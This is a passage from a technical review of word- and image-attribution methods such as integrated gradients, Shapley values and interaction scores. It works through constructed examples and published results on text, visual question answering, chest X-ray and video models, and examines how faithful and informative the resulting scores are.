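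| IG, zero baseline | 100% | 83% | 29% | 31% |
| IG, padding baseline | 100% | 85% | 79% | 14% |
| LIME | 100% | 85% | 98% | 77% |

The best method for BERT is the worst for ordered pairs in the LSTM, where it finds only about half of the planted words. Gradient times input shows the opposite pattern. LIME always scores close to the best method, but it requires running the model on thousands of altered texts. Each model was trained only once, so small differences may not be reliable, but random variation in training is unlikely to explain a gap of 60 points.

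The Kazemi and Elqursh classifier also reads the question with an LSTM. Of the methods Bastings and colleagues tested, the closest to Mudrakarta and colleagues' is IG on the LSTM with a padding baseline and probabilities as the output. On short reviews, it found 95% of single planted words and 78% of those in ordered pairs. Summing absolute gradients, as Kim and Zhang do, found 96% and 51%. This gives some reason to prefer IG for combinations such as "how many" in a recurrent network. It doesn't directly test Kim and Zhang's scores, because Bastings and colleagues took gradients of the classifier's output rather than the distance D. Their classifiers also took no image as input, and a planted word that always determines the label is much easier to detect than an ordinary noun with a moderate effect.

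The choice of output mattered for IG. On online comments that BERT classified as toxic or not, IG with a mask baseline found 69% of single planted words when it explained the score before conversion, and only 27% or 28% when it explained the probability. The plain gradient's results hardly changed. With two classes, the slope of the probability is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂s/∂x

where s is the score before conversion. At the real input, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word, so it can't change their order. IG adds up slopes from many points, and the factor varies along the way. It therefore gives more weight to the part of the path where the model is undecided.

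In a VQA classifier with thousands of answers, even the plain gradient can rank words differently for the two outputs. The slope of an answer's probability then also depends on how the word affects rival answers:

∂pₐ/∂x = pₐ × (∂sₐ/∂x − Σ_b p_b ∂s_b/∂x)

This is why the slope for "many" was so small in the dog-counting example.

### Changing the baseline and the path

IG depends on a baseline and a path, and *IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) replaces both. It starts at the input being explained and moves in small steps that bring the model's internal representation closer to that of a reference, a real example from another class. The point where it stops becomes the baseline, and the steps become the path along which it adds up gradients. The path therefore depends on the model and the input, whereas ordinary IG uses a straight line for every model.

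Zhuo and Ge illustrate the difference with F = max(x₁, x₂ − 1), the input (3, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, x₁ is always larger than x₂ − 1, so x₁ gets the full credit of 3 and x₂ gets nothing. Their method first lowers x₁ from 3 to 2, which reduces the output by 1. The two terms are then equal, and both have to fall for the output to fall further. If x₁ and x₂ share the remaining 2 equally, x₁ gets a total credit of 2 and x₂ gets 1. The path ends at (0, 1).

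They consider a zero score for x₂ counterintuitive. But setting x₂ to zero in the real input would leave the output at 3, so zero is the right score for someone who wants to know the effect of removing x₂. A positive score is right for someone who wants to know whether x₂ could keep the output up if x₁ fell.

Zhuo and Ge tested IG² on text using TREC, a collection of questions. The classifier only sorts the questions by the type of answer they need, such as a person or a place. Ordinary IG with a zero baseline gave high scores to all the question words. IG² kept high scores for "where" and "who", which each strongly indicate one type, and gave much lower scores to "what" and "which", which occur with almost every type. It also lowered the score of "how", whose meaning depends on the next word.

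Zhuo and Ge favour the new scores partly because the scores fit people's sense of grammar, which is an argument from plausibility. TREC does not record which words the classifier relied on. The evidence for greater faithfulness comes from insertion and deletion tests.

| Method | Baseline | Path | Insertion area (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | Zero embeddings | Straight | 0.937 | 0.159 |
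| Guided IG | Zero embeddings | Follows small gradients | 0.938 | 0.156 |
| Expected IG | Real questions of other types | Straight | 0.940 | 0.141 |
| IG² | Found from the model | Found from the model | 0.942 | 0.140 |

IG² has the best results, but only by a little. In the deletion test, it reduces the area by 0.019 compared with ordinary IG. Expected IG, which keeps the straight path but uses real questions as baselines, reduces it by 0.018. Guided IG, which changes only the path, reduces it by 0.003. Most of IG²'s improvement therefore seems to come from the baseline. By these tests, its scores are at most slightly more faithful for this classifier, and a user could get almost the same result with Expected IG.

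IG and IG² may also both be right about "what", because they make different comparisons. The word may help the classifier infer that a question probably isn't about a person or a place when the comparison is with an empty question, but it can't explain a difference from another question that also begins with "what". Zhuo and Ge find that their scores are sensitive to the class of the reference.

The choice of baseline affects how to interpret the high scores of generic words in VQA. Mudrakarta and colleagues suspect that their classifier uses these words to work out the type of answer, and the empty question they use as a baseline gives it no type. If the baseline for "how many dogs are there" were "how many cats are there", IG would give all the credit to "dogs". The generic words would score zero because they are the same in both questions, even though the model had not changed. Their high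 scores in the 2018 study therefore show that they matter compared with having no question. Nouns could still determine how the model's answers differ between two questions of the same type.

### Known evidence in vision-language models

Some tests from 2026 apply the idea of known evidence to vision-language models, but they score parts of medical images instead of words. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, used X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities. They asked six open models whether there was evidence of each abnormality. Because a model might answer correctly without using the marked region, they kept a question only if it passed three checks:

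- The model answered correctly.
- Its answer changed when an image editor removed the abnormality from the box.
- Its answer stayed the same when the editor altered the rest of the image.

For direct yes-or-no answers, this left 1,880 model-question pairs. Xiong and colleagues then compared 11 attribution methods by how much each method's highlighted regions overlapped with the experts' boxes. They measured overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover.

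| Method | IoU, fixed cut-off | IoU, tuned cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 13.2% | 26.4% |
| Occlusion | 20.4% | 25.8% |
| Attention weights | 14.0% | 25.3% |

A pixel counts as highlighted if its score reaches the cut-off. With the same cut-off for every method, occlusion looked clearly better than IG. When Xiong and colleagues used separate examples to choose a cut-off for each method and model, IG did slightly better. Occlusion's apparent advantage therefore came mostly from how scores were converted into boxes.

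None of the three methods did well, even after tuning. A method that combines attention weights with gradients covered the experts' boxes almost completely, but only because it highlighted nearly everything. Its average IoU over the 1,880 examples was about 26.3%, nearly the same as tuned IG's. By IoU, the tuned methods were no better than marking almost the whole picture, although they were somewhat more precise about which parts they marked.

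Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, reached 37.9%. It divides the X-ray into anatomical regions, blacks out each one and records how much the probability of the original answer falls. Part of its advantage may come from its regions, which follow the definitions in one of the three datasets. Its lead was largest on that dataset, at 54.3% against 39.2% for the next best method. On another dataset, it scored 14.9% against 13.6% for occlusion.

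The three checks ensure that the marked region was necessary for the answer, but not that the model used nothing else, so a method that also highlighted another useful region would score unfairly low. The checks also removed most of the questions, leaving about 1.5% to 20% for each model and dataset, so the results describe an unusual minority of cases.

*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests whether heatmaps from medical vision-language models overlap the marked abnormality more than they overlap misplaced boxes, whether they match radiologists' outlines, and whether hiding the highlighted patches affects the output. Every vision-language model failed at least one of these tests, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three, so the tests can be passed. But a vision-language model's heatmap may still be faithful if it fails the first two. If the model ignored the abnormality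 and answered from something else in the picture, a faithful heatmap would miss the radiologists' outlines.

Neither study can settle which method ranks question words best, because neighbouring pixels are largely interchangeable, whereas replacing a single word such as "red" can reverse the right answer. The checks that Xiong and colleagues used would be easier to apply to question words than their results. A researcher could select questions where changing one word alters the model's answer but rewording the rest doesn't, then see which methods rank that word first.

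## What can such a score show in principle?

Some limits of word scores follow from how the methods define the scores, so no experiment can remove them. Suppose a model gives the answer "red" a probability of 0.20 when the question is empty and 0.80 when the question is "what color is the ball". If integrated gradients (IG) gives "color" a score of 0.40, it attributes two thirds of the 0.60 rise to that word.

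That score compares the full question with an empty one, so it doesn't determine what happens when "shape" replaces "color". IG adds up slopes along the line between those two inputs, and "what shape is the ball" lies off that line. Two models could behave identically on and near the line, and so give every word of the original question the same IG score, yet one could give "red" a probability of 0.05 for the new question while the other still gives it 0.80. Occlusion and Shapley values have the same limitation, because they remove words but never insert new ones.

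### What a zero or a higher score leaves open

A word can have an attribution score of zero even though the answer depends on it. In this invented example, the question has two words and the output is the model's score for one answer.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| First only | 0 |
| Second only | −1 |
| Both | 1 |

The second word lowers the output by 1 when it is alone and raises it by 1 when the first word is present. Its Shapley value is the average of these two effects, which is zero, while the first word's is 1. Yet deleting the second word from the full question cuts the output from 1 to 0. IG gives the same scores for F = x₁ − (x₁ − x₂)², a function that matches the table, because x₁ always equals x₂ on the straight line IG follows, and a small change in x₂ there has no effect.

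*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs a more extreme case for SHAP, a family of methods that computes Shapley values by averaging over data for the absent features. Its model has two features, and fixing the first is enough to determine the prediction, yet the first scores 0 and the second 1/2. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds similar failures in models whose output can change only at a limited rate. Limiting that rate therefore doesn't rule out these failures, though we can't tell from constructed models how common they are in trained ones.

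A word that the model ignores should score zero. IG guarantees this, as do Shapley values that replace absent words with a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that the guarantee fails for Shapley values that average over realistic inputs instead. In their example, the function is y², which ignores x, and the input is x = 5, y = 5. In almost all the other data, x is 1 and y is 1 or 2. Knowing that x is 5 therefore reveals that y is 5, and x gets half of the credit, about 11 out of 22.5. In a question, "many" could get credit in the same way from a model that reads only "how", because "many" usually follows "how".

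Sundararajan and Najmi also list demand monotonicity: if raising an input never lowers the output, raising it should never lower that input's score. IG lacks this property. For example, suppose the function is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ fixed at 1 and a baseline of (0, 0). Raising x₂ from 0.5 to 3 doubles the output from 0.5 to 1, but the IG score of x₂ falls from 0.5 to 0. Its Shapley value rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

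### Two functions that agree on every deletion

The next two functions show that IG depends on more than the model's response to whole words:

F = x₁x₂  and  G = x₁x₂²

Each input is 1 if its word is present and 0 if absent. Both functions return 1 when both words are present and 0 otherwise, so we cannot distinguish them by deleting words.

On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both inputs equal α. The slopes of F there are both α, and those of G are α² and 2α². IG averages these slopes from α = 0 to α = 1.

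| | F = x₁x₂ | G = x₁x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both words | 1 | 1 |
| Output with one word or none | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/3, 2/3) |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, explain the difference. IG divides the credit for a product of powers in proportion to the exponents, whereas Shapley values divide it equally. For x₁x₂⁹, IG would give x₂ 90% of the credit, although the model's response to deletions would not change. They also show that, under a continuity condition, how a gradient-based method divides the credit for such products determines its scores for every function that a power series can represent. The exponent rule therefore affects many smooth models, although it is easiest to see in a model with two inputs.

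### Points between words

IG's dependence on the exponents is a defect when the goal is to find out which words an answer needs, because F and G need exactly the same words. The higher score for x₂ in G comes entirely from inputs such as (0.5, 0.5), which don't correspond to any question a person could type.

The same difference could be informative to someone interested in replacements. Suppose a related word had an embedding halfway between the second word and the padding token. Replacing the second word with it would lower F from 1 to 0.5 and G from 1 to 0.25. G's higher score would then correctly indicate that G reacts more strongly to the substitution.

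Real words seldom lie on IG's straight line, so *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) proposed a path that bends away from it. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) picks evenly spaced points on the line and looks for the words nearest to them. Both methods require every coordinate to move steadily from the baseline to the input word. Few words satisfy this in hundreds of dimensions, so the newer method shifts the words it finds until they do. The resulting path stays closer to the vocabulary but still doesn't consist of real words.

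Two papers describe the path as a practical problem for language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares a gradient method with a version that sums gradients along IG's path, and finds that the unfamiliar inputs on the path make the scores worse. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) points out that the path can run through regions where the gradients are close to zero, even though changing a token would clearly alter the output. Since IG's scores must still add up to the total change in the output, credit that one token misses this way goes to others.

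For a short question, a researcher can check how much the points between words affect the IG scores by computing Shapley values with the same padding tokens. The two methods agree exactly if the model's output at every point between words is a blend of its outputs for whole-word deletions. F meets this condition, and its value at (0.5, 0.5) is 0.25, the average over the four deletion patterns, but G does not, because its value there is 0.125. If IG and Shapley values differ by more than their approximation errors, the model's behaviour between words has influenced the IG scores.

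### An impossibility result

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a broader limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024). For any attribution method that is complete and linear, such as IG or SHAP, the scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves. The result assumes that the model comes from a moderately rich class of functions, a condition that Bilodeau and colleagues consider easy for neural networks to meet.

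An example with one input shows how this happens. Let x be the strength of a word, from 0 at the baseline to 1 in the real question. In model A, the output rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 and would keep rising beyond x = 1. In model B, it rises from 0.2 to 0.9 at x = 0.95, then falls to 0.8 at x = 1. The word scores 0.6 in both models, because completeness requires the score of a single input to equal the total change in output.

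Now suppose someone uses the score to decide whether making the word slightly stronger would raise the output. The right answer is "yes" for model A and "no" for model B, but any rule based only on the score must treat them alike. If the rule gives "yes" 70% of the time when the score is 0.6, it is right 70% of the time for A and 30% of the time for B. Flipping a weighted coin without examining the model would do equally well. The rule's sensitivity (how often it detects the behaviour) and specificity (how often it correctly reports its absence) add up to no more than 1.

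The same construction works with many words. If we add together one such function per word, each word gets the IG score or Shapley value of its own function, and each function can bend near the real input without changing its value at the baseline or the input. The construction doesn't work if the baseline is almost identical to the input, because there is no room for the bend.

"No better than random guessing" therefore describes the worst case: any rule for reading the scores fails on some models in the class. The rule may still be right more than half the time on models that people actually train. In Bastings and colleagues' test with planted words, for example, IG ranked a single planted word first in every case for their LSTM classifier on short reviews. The theorem allows such successes but does not guarantee that they will carry over to another model or another question.

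Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to three common uses of attribution: describing how a model behaves near an input, finding features it wrongly relies on, and advising people how to change a decision about them. The result doesn't affect what completeness directly guarantees. For example, if a question differs from its baseline in only one word, that word's score is exactly the change in the model's output when the word is restored.

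How far the theorem applies to VQA depends on what counts as a nearby input. A slightly brighter pixel is a realistic change to a photograph, but a slightly different embedding of "ball" usually doesn't correspond to any word. Replacing "ball" with "box" may be a large change in the embedding. The scores don't determine the effect of that change either, for the simpler reason, given at the start of this section, that the methods compute them without using the new question.

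### Are real models that flexible?

One reply is that trained models may not contain bends like the one in model B. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) work out how simple a model must be for an explanation of it to be informative. They call an explanation informative if the functions that could have produced the prediction are less able to fit random labels once the explanation has ruled some out. This is a weak requirement, since any reduction counts.

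Plain gradients are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function. They are informative if the function's slopes are limited in size and can change only gradually, but limiting their size alone isn't enough. SHAP scores are informative for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. They remain uninformative for trees of unlimited depth even when each feature has its own tree and the model adds the results, so interactions between features are not the only obstacle.

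Günther and colleagues suggest that IG might behave differently, because its path covers more of the input space than a single point does. With one input this seems right, since small ripples cancel out along the path. With two inputs they need not. Consider

F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.001 sin(1000(x₁ − x₂))

This function stays within 0.001 of x₁ + x₂. But on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the ripple adds exactly 1 to the slope for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the slope for x₂. IG therefore gives (2, 0), while Shapley values are within 0.001 of (1, 1). IG's total is correct, but a ripple too small to affect any answer has changed how it divides the credit.

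Nobody would expect a trained network to contain this particular ripple, so the reply is somewhat persuasive. It would be more persuasive if researchers measured how quickly the slopes of VQA models change around real questions. According to *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025), if a model is smooth enough, every method that is complete, linear and sensitive to the right features gives gradient times input plus a remainder. When the remainder is small, the choice among these methods hardly matters.

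Another option is to publish evidence of stability along with the scores. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for models that use tables of personal data. Its card for a rejected loan application states how far the applicant's other details can change before the advice stops being valid. A card for a VQA answer could list the nouns that can replace "ball" without changing the score of "color" by more than a stated amount. Producing it would take many more runs of the model, but readers would no longer have to assume that the score applies to similar questions.

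### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that running the model repeatedly on suitable inputs can work better than more complicated attribution methods, once someone has stated exactly what they want to know.

Testing word replacements in VQA often takes little compute. To find out whether an answer depends on "symmetrical", a researcher can replace the word with 100 randomly chosen adjectives, which takes 101 runs including the original question. IG with 100 steps needs a similar number of runs and also requires gradients. If 20 of the 100 replacements change the answer, the share of all adjectives in the list that would change it is probably between about 12% and 28%. The test doesn't need a theory of how to assign credit to words, and its result applies directly to questions that people could ask.

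The difficulty is the number of possible edits. With 100 alternatives for each word of a twelve-word question, there are 1,200 ways to change one word and 660,000 ways to change two. Attribution might help choose which ones to try, as it did when Mudrakarta and colleagues built their misleading phrases from high-scoring words. The scores don't have to be right in general to be useful for this, as long as they lead to more failures than a guide that takes less computation, such as word frequency.

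### A word that works through the image

In VQA, a score computed with the image kept in the baseline also mixes a word's own effect with its effect through the picture.

Suppose the question is "who caught the frisbee", the picture shows a dog with a frisbee, and the answer is "dog". Model A has learned that questions about frisbees are often about dogs, so the word "frisbee" raises the score for "dog" by 2 whatever the picture shows. In model B, the word adds 2 only if a frisbee is visible. The dog in the picture adds 1 in both models. These invented scores compare the picture with one of an empty lawn and leave the rest of the question unchanged.

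| | Neither | Word only | Picture only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

With the picture fixed, adding "frisbee" raises the output from 1 to 3 in both models, so the word scores 2 in both. Model A relies on a pattern in language, while model B connects the word with an object in the picture. The difference appears only in the "word only" column, which methods that never change the picture don't measure.

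*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) fills in all four columns for models that classify an image together with a text. It separates the effect of each part alone from the joint effect, which is what remains:

joint effect = both − word only − picture only + neither

The paper treats the whole text as one part, but the same calculation works for a single word. For model A, the word's own effect is 2, the picture's is 1 and their joint effect is 0. For model B, these three effects are 0, 1 and 2.

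An ordinary Shapley value doesn't show this distinction because it divides the joint effect equally. In model B, the word would get 1 and the picture 2, the same as in a model where they contributed those amounts independently. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) divides the joint effect of image and text this way to put their scores on one scale. That is reasonable for that purpose, but the scores don't show whether the image and text interacted.

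The result also depends on the replacement picture. If it contained a frisbee but no dog, the word would raise model B's score by 2 there as well, and the joint effect would vanish. *Which Modality Decides?* can average over several replacement pictures. If one in four contained a frisbee, the word would have an effect of 0.5 on its own in model B and a joint effect of 1.5. Readers therefore need to know what the replacement pictures showed to interpret a joint effect.

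### Interaction scores

Interaction scores extend this arithmetic to individual parts of the image. *MultiSHAP* (2025) gives one to every pair of a question word and an image patch. For a patch p, a word t and a set S of other inputs that are present, it calculates

Δ(S) = v(S with p and t) − v(S with p) − v(S with t) + v(S)

and takes a weighted average over all the sets S. A positive score means that the word and the patch contribute more together than separately. A negative score means that they conflict or duplicate each other.

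The sign of two words' joint effect can show whether either word is enough for an answer or both are necessary. The joint effect is the model's score with both words, minus its scores with each word alone, plus its score with neither, where the score is 1 if the model gives the answer and 0 otherwise. If either word is enough, the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. If both are necessary, it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Shapley values don't show this difference because they give each word 1/2 in both cases.

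Scoring every pair of a word and an image patch takes a lot of computation. Twelve words and a 14-by-14 grid of patches form 2,352 pairs, and the 208 inputs have too many subsets to test, so the scores have to be estimated. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) offers a more efficient approximation, but for models that measure how well a text matches an image.

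Interaction scores don't escape the problem of F and G either. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe two methods, Shapley–Taylor, which only keeps or removes whole inputs, and Integrated Hessians, which applies IG twice. Their formulas give these results at (1, 1):

| Method and function | x₁ alone | x₂ alone | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor, F or G | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Hessians, F | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
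| Integrated Hessians, G | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

In both F and G, neither input has any effect without the other. For whole words, Shapley–Taylor's result is therefore easier to defend than that of Integrated Hessians, which assigns each input an effect of its own. That effect again comes from points between words.

Scoring pairs is also not enough for questions that depend on more than two inputs at once. To answer "is the cup left of the plate", a model may need the word "left", the patch with the cup and the patch with the plate. If the output is 1 when all three are present and 0 otherwise, Shapley–Taylor scores limited to pairs give each of the three pairs 1/3, although no pair has any effect without the third input. Scoring triples would fix this, but 208 inputs form almost 1.5 million triples.

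## How much of the credit goes to words rather than the image?

A twelve-word question about an image divided into 196 patches gives the model about sixteen times as many patches as words. Suppose each word scores 0.05 and each patch 0.005. The words add up to 0.60 and the patches to 0.98, so the image gets 62% of the total even though each word scores ten times as high as each patch. Whether the question or the image gets more credit therefore depends on whether we add the scores or average them.

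Word scores computed with the image held fixed can't show how much of the credit goes to words rather than the image, because they leave out the image's contribution. To judge whether a word's score is large, a reader needs image scores from the same calculation.

The image's share of the credit also depends on the size of the patches, because studies that compare text with images usually drop the signs of the scores before adding them up. Suppose the left half of a picture raises the output by 0.5 and the right half lowers it by 0.2, whatever else is present. The picture gets 0.3 if it is scored as one input, but 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 if it is scored as two halves.

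### A measure of the text share

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, define the text share of a prediction as

T-SHAP = Φ_T / (Φ_T + Φ_I)

where Φ_T is the sum of the absolute Shapley values of all text tokens and Φ_I is the same sum for the image patches. The rest is the image's share, V-SHAP. An absent text token becomes a mask token, and an absent patch becomes black. To stop the image from winning by sheer numbers, they cut it into about as many patches as the text has tokens, which is 16 for most of their examples. The same picture therefore gets smaller patches when the text is longer.

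They estimate the Shapley values for a 40-token example from only 81 combinations of inputs, and argue that the errors average out over a dataset. But noise in absolute scores doesn't cancel out, as the example of "the" showed. Errors of about the same size for every token also pull the text share towards 50%.

Earlier studies measured the image's importance by how much accuracy drops when the image is missing. Parcalabescu and Frank object that this misses cases where a model uses the image but misreads it, since its answer is wrong with or without the image. Accuracy also fails as a measure when the task is to decide whether a caption fits an image. If the image shows a dog and the caption describes a cat, the right answer is "no", and a model will probably still answer "no" when the image is missing.

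They applied the measure to three types of classifier. ALBEF appears twice in the table because they tested versions with different further training.

| Model | VQA | Matching captions | Random captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | 51.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
| CLIP | not tested | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| ALBEF, trained further on image retrieval | not tested | 63.4% | 54.3% |
| ALBEF, trained further on VQA | 66.7% | 64.1% | 62.8% |

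LXMERT relies mostly on the image when the caption fits and mostly on the text when it doesn't, so no single number describes its reliance on text. That reliance also varies between individual examples, with a standard deviation of about 12 points.

Parcalabescu and Frank compare their result for LXMERT on VQA with the Perceptual Score, which measures how much accuracy drops when a random image or question replaces the real one. That score is 32.5 for the image and 41.6 for the text. They present this as a preference for text, in contrast to their own balanced result of 51.5% for text. But text accounts for 56% of the two scores combined, which isn't far from 51.5%.

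A balanced share also doesn't show that a model combines the two inputs, because Shapley values hide joint effects by dividing them equally.

### Models that write their answers

In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (2024), Parcalabescu and Frank extended the measure to models that generate text. Each input has a separate Shapley value for every token of the answer. They rescale the values for each answer token so that their absolute values add up to 1, average them over the answer, and then calculate the text share as before.

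On 100 VQA questions, Parcalabescu and Frank measured a text share of 85% for mPLUG-Owl3, 87% for BakLLaVA, 89% for LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna and 97% for LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral. Across the tasks they tested, the share was 1 to 30 points lower when the models explained their answers. They leave open whether text dominates because of the models' training and design or because of verbal clues in the tasks.

Some of the text's share of the credit may come from instructions in the prompt rather than from the question. Deleting an instruction to answer in one word, for example, could make the original answer much less likely. That would raise the text share without showing how much the words of the question matter.

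In *How do VLMs balance reliance on image and text across languages?*, Nguyen (2025) tested how much the result depends on the number of patches. The table gives the figures for a model called Pangea on English yes-or-no questions. The last column, calculated from the shares, compares an average text token with an average patch.

| Patches per text token | Text share | Image share | Token's score relative to patch's |
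|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.5 | 96.2% | 3.8% | 13 times |
| About 1 | 93.3% | 6.7% | 14 times |
| About 2 | 89.7% | 10.3% | 17 times |

Smaller patches raise the image's total score but lower the average score per patch, so both figures depend on the patch size as well as the model. Each row is based on only 20 questions, but the text share moved in the same direction in all eight languages tested. Text still receives about 90% of the credit when there are twice as many patches as tokens, so the choice of patch size doesn't account for its dominance.

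Nguyen also found that LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy on open-ended English questions fell from 48.7% to 12.6% when a random image replaced the right one. The text share for these questions was 89%, so the image received 11% of the credit but accounted for about three quarters of the accuracy. Bengali was missing from the model's training data, and accuracy on open-ended questions in that language was 2.3%. The text share was still 82.7%, so words that a model can barely read can evidently have a large influence on its output.

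Adding up the attention weights on each input's tokens, without matching the numbers of tokens, gives the opposite ranking. *Why Context Matters in VQA & Reasoning* (Amara, Klein and colleagues, 2024) did this for 100 yes-or-no questions that only the image could answer. In three LLaVA models and PaliGemma, the image always received more attention than the question. This was also true when the image was completely black, so the high total probably reflects the number of image tokens more than any use of the picture. In the same study, telling a LLaVA model to pay more attention to an accompanying text changed its accuracy but not its distribution of attention.

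### Six video models

How inputs are counted matters even more with video, because a model may receive well over a hundred frames. For their six multiple-choice models, Pollard and Wray counted each frame, word, number and punctuation mark as one input. Each question came with 10 frames for FrozenBiLM and InternVideo, 16 for VideoLLaMA2, 64 for LLaVA-Video, 128 for LongVA and 180 for VideoLLaMA3.

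Fifty questions came from EgoSchema (three-minute first-person videos), and 60 each came from HD-EPIC (kitchen recordings), MVBench (clips of about 16 seconds) and LVBench (videos of about an hour). The Shapley values explain the score of the correct option's letter before the softmax. Pollard and Wray removed a frame by setting its pixels to zero and a word by replacing it with whitespace.

They estimated the values from 5,000 sampled combinations of inputs (coalitions). They chose that number by checking the error for FrozenBiLM on one long question. FrozenBiLM receives only 10 frames and VideoLLaMA3 receives 18 times as many, so the check is weak evidence of the error for VideoLLaMA3.

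Their two measures treat the video, the question and the answer options as separate parts. For the video, they are

Modality Contribution = S_V / (S_V + S_Q + S_A)

Per-Feature Contribution = m_V / (m_V + m_Q + m_A)

where S is the sum of the absolute Shapley values in a part and m is their mean. The letters V, Q and A stand for video, question and answer options. Each measure would be one third for every part if the parts contributed equally.

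For VideoLLaMA3 on EgoSchema, the two measures rank the video differently.

| | Video | Question | Answer options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of inputs | 180 | about 24 | about 109 |
| Modality Contribution | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Per-Feature Contribution | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

The video ranks second by total contribution and last by average contribution. Dividing each total by its number of inputs and rescaling the results to sum to 1 gives 0.13, 0.46 and 0.41. These are close to the published averages, so the rankings differ almost entirely because the video has so many frames.

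### Influence and accuracy

Pollard and Wray also removed each part completely and measured the change in accuracy. LLaVA-Video answered 72% of the EgoSchema questions correctly with nothing removed.

| Part | Modality Contribution | Per-Feature Contribution | Change in accuracy when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| Question | 0.15 | 0.36 | +0.04 |
| Answer options | 0.70 | 0.48 | −0.58 |

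An average question word has more than twice the influence of an average frame, yet the model's accuracy rises by 0.04 without the question and falls by 0.26 without the video. With 50 questions, the rise is a net change of two answers, which could easily be chance. For example, six wrong answers might have become right and four right ones wrong. The fall is a net change of 13 answers, which is unlikely to be chance.

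Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing the score of a single word or frame with the effect of removing a whole part of the input. Modality Contribution is the fairer comparison, but it gives the question and the video equal scores, so it doesn't predict the difference either.

The main reason is that accuracy depends on which option scores highest, and an input can raise the scores of several options at once, as "many" did for "2" and "3" in the dog-counting example. In this invented example, the question raises both options' scores equally, while the video raises only the correct option's score.

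| Inputs present | Correct option | Wrong option | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and video | 4 | 3.5 | Correct |
| Video only | 1 | 0.5 | Correct |
| Question only | 3 | 3.5 | Wrong |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | Wrong |

The question gets 3 of the 4 points of credit for the correct option's score and the video gets 1, but removing the question never changes the choice, because the video determines the answer.

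LLaVA-Video may work in a similar way. When Pollard and Wray explained the scores of the wrong options instead, the Per-Feature Contribution was 0.40 for the question and 0.17 for the video, almost the same as for the correct option. This fits the idea that question words move the scores of all the options together, but doesn't prove it, because these measures don't show the direction or size of each change.

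The signs of the scores match the changes in accuracy better. When Pollard and Wray removed only the frames with positive scores, LLaVA-Video's accuracy fell by 0.26, the same drop as removing the whole video. Removing the question words with positive scores lowered it by only 0.02, and removing the frames with negative scores raised it by 0.06. However, the signs show whether an input supports the correct option, so the researchers had to know the right answer to decide what to remove.

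On EgoSchema and MVBench, all four newer models lost more accuracy without the video than without the question. Results were mixed on the other two datasets. On HD-EPIC, for example, LongVA lost 0.08 without the video and 0.12 without the question.

### Adding wrong options

Pollard and Wray suspected that the usual four or five answer options make it too easy to answer from the text, so they added 5, 10, 15 or 20 wrong options from other questions in the same dataset. The Per-Feature Contribution fell for the answer options and rose for the video and the question.

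Some of this change comes from averaging. Suppose the average frame, question word and option word score 1, 2 and 3, which gives the video a Per-Feature Contribution of 1/6. If new options triple the number of option words and the added words have no effect, the average option word's score falls to 1. The video's contribution then rises to 1/4, even though the frames influence the model as much as before.

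The accuracy figures are better evidence. On EgoSchema with the original five options, LLaVA-Video scored 0.72 with the video and 0.46 without it, while guessing would give 0.20. With ten more options, it scored 0.68 with the video and 0.20 without it, while guessing would give 0.07. Without the video, the model kept half of its advantage over guessing in the original test and about a fifth in the harder one, so the added options did make it depend more on the video.

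This didn't happen everywhere. On LVBench, removing the video lowered VideoLLaMA3's accuracy by 0.20 with the original options and by 0.15 with ten more. On HD-EPIC, the extra options lowered some models' accuracy to about 10%, so removing the video couldn't lower it much further.

### Do the models rely too much on text?

The best evidence that models rely on the words is how well they answer without visual input. LLaVA-Video scores 46% on EgoSchema without the video, well above the 20% expected from guessing. This is a weakness of the test as well as the model, because the wording evidently gives away some answers.

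Caption tests by Parcalabescu and Frank also suggest that BakLLaVA relies more on words than on the image. When given a true caption and a false one together, it picked the true one 83% of the time. When asked about one caption at a time, it rejected every caption, true or false, and scored 50%. Given both, it probably chose the more plausible sentence, with little help from the picture.

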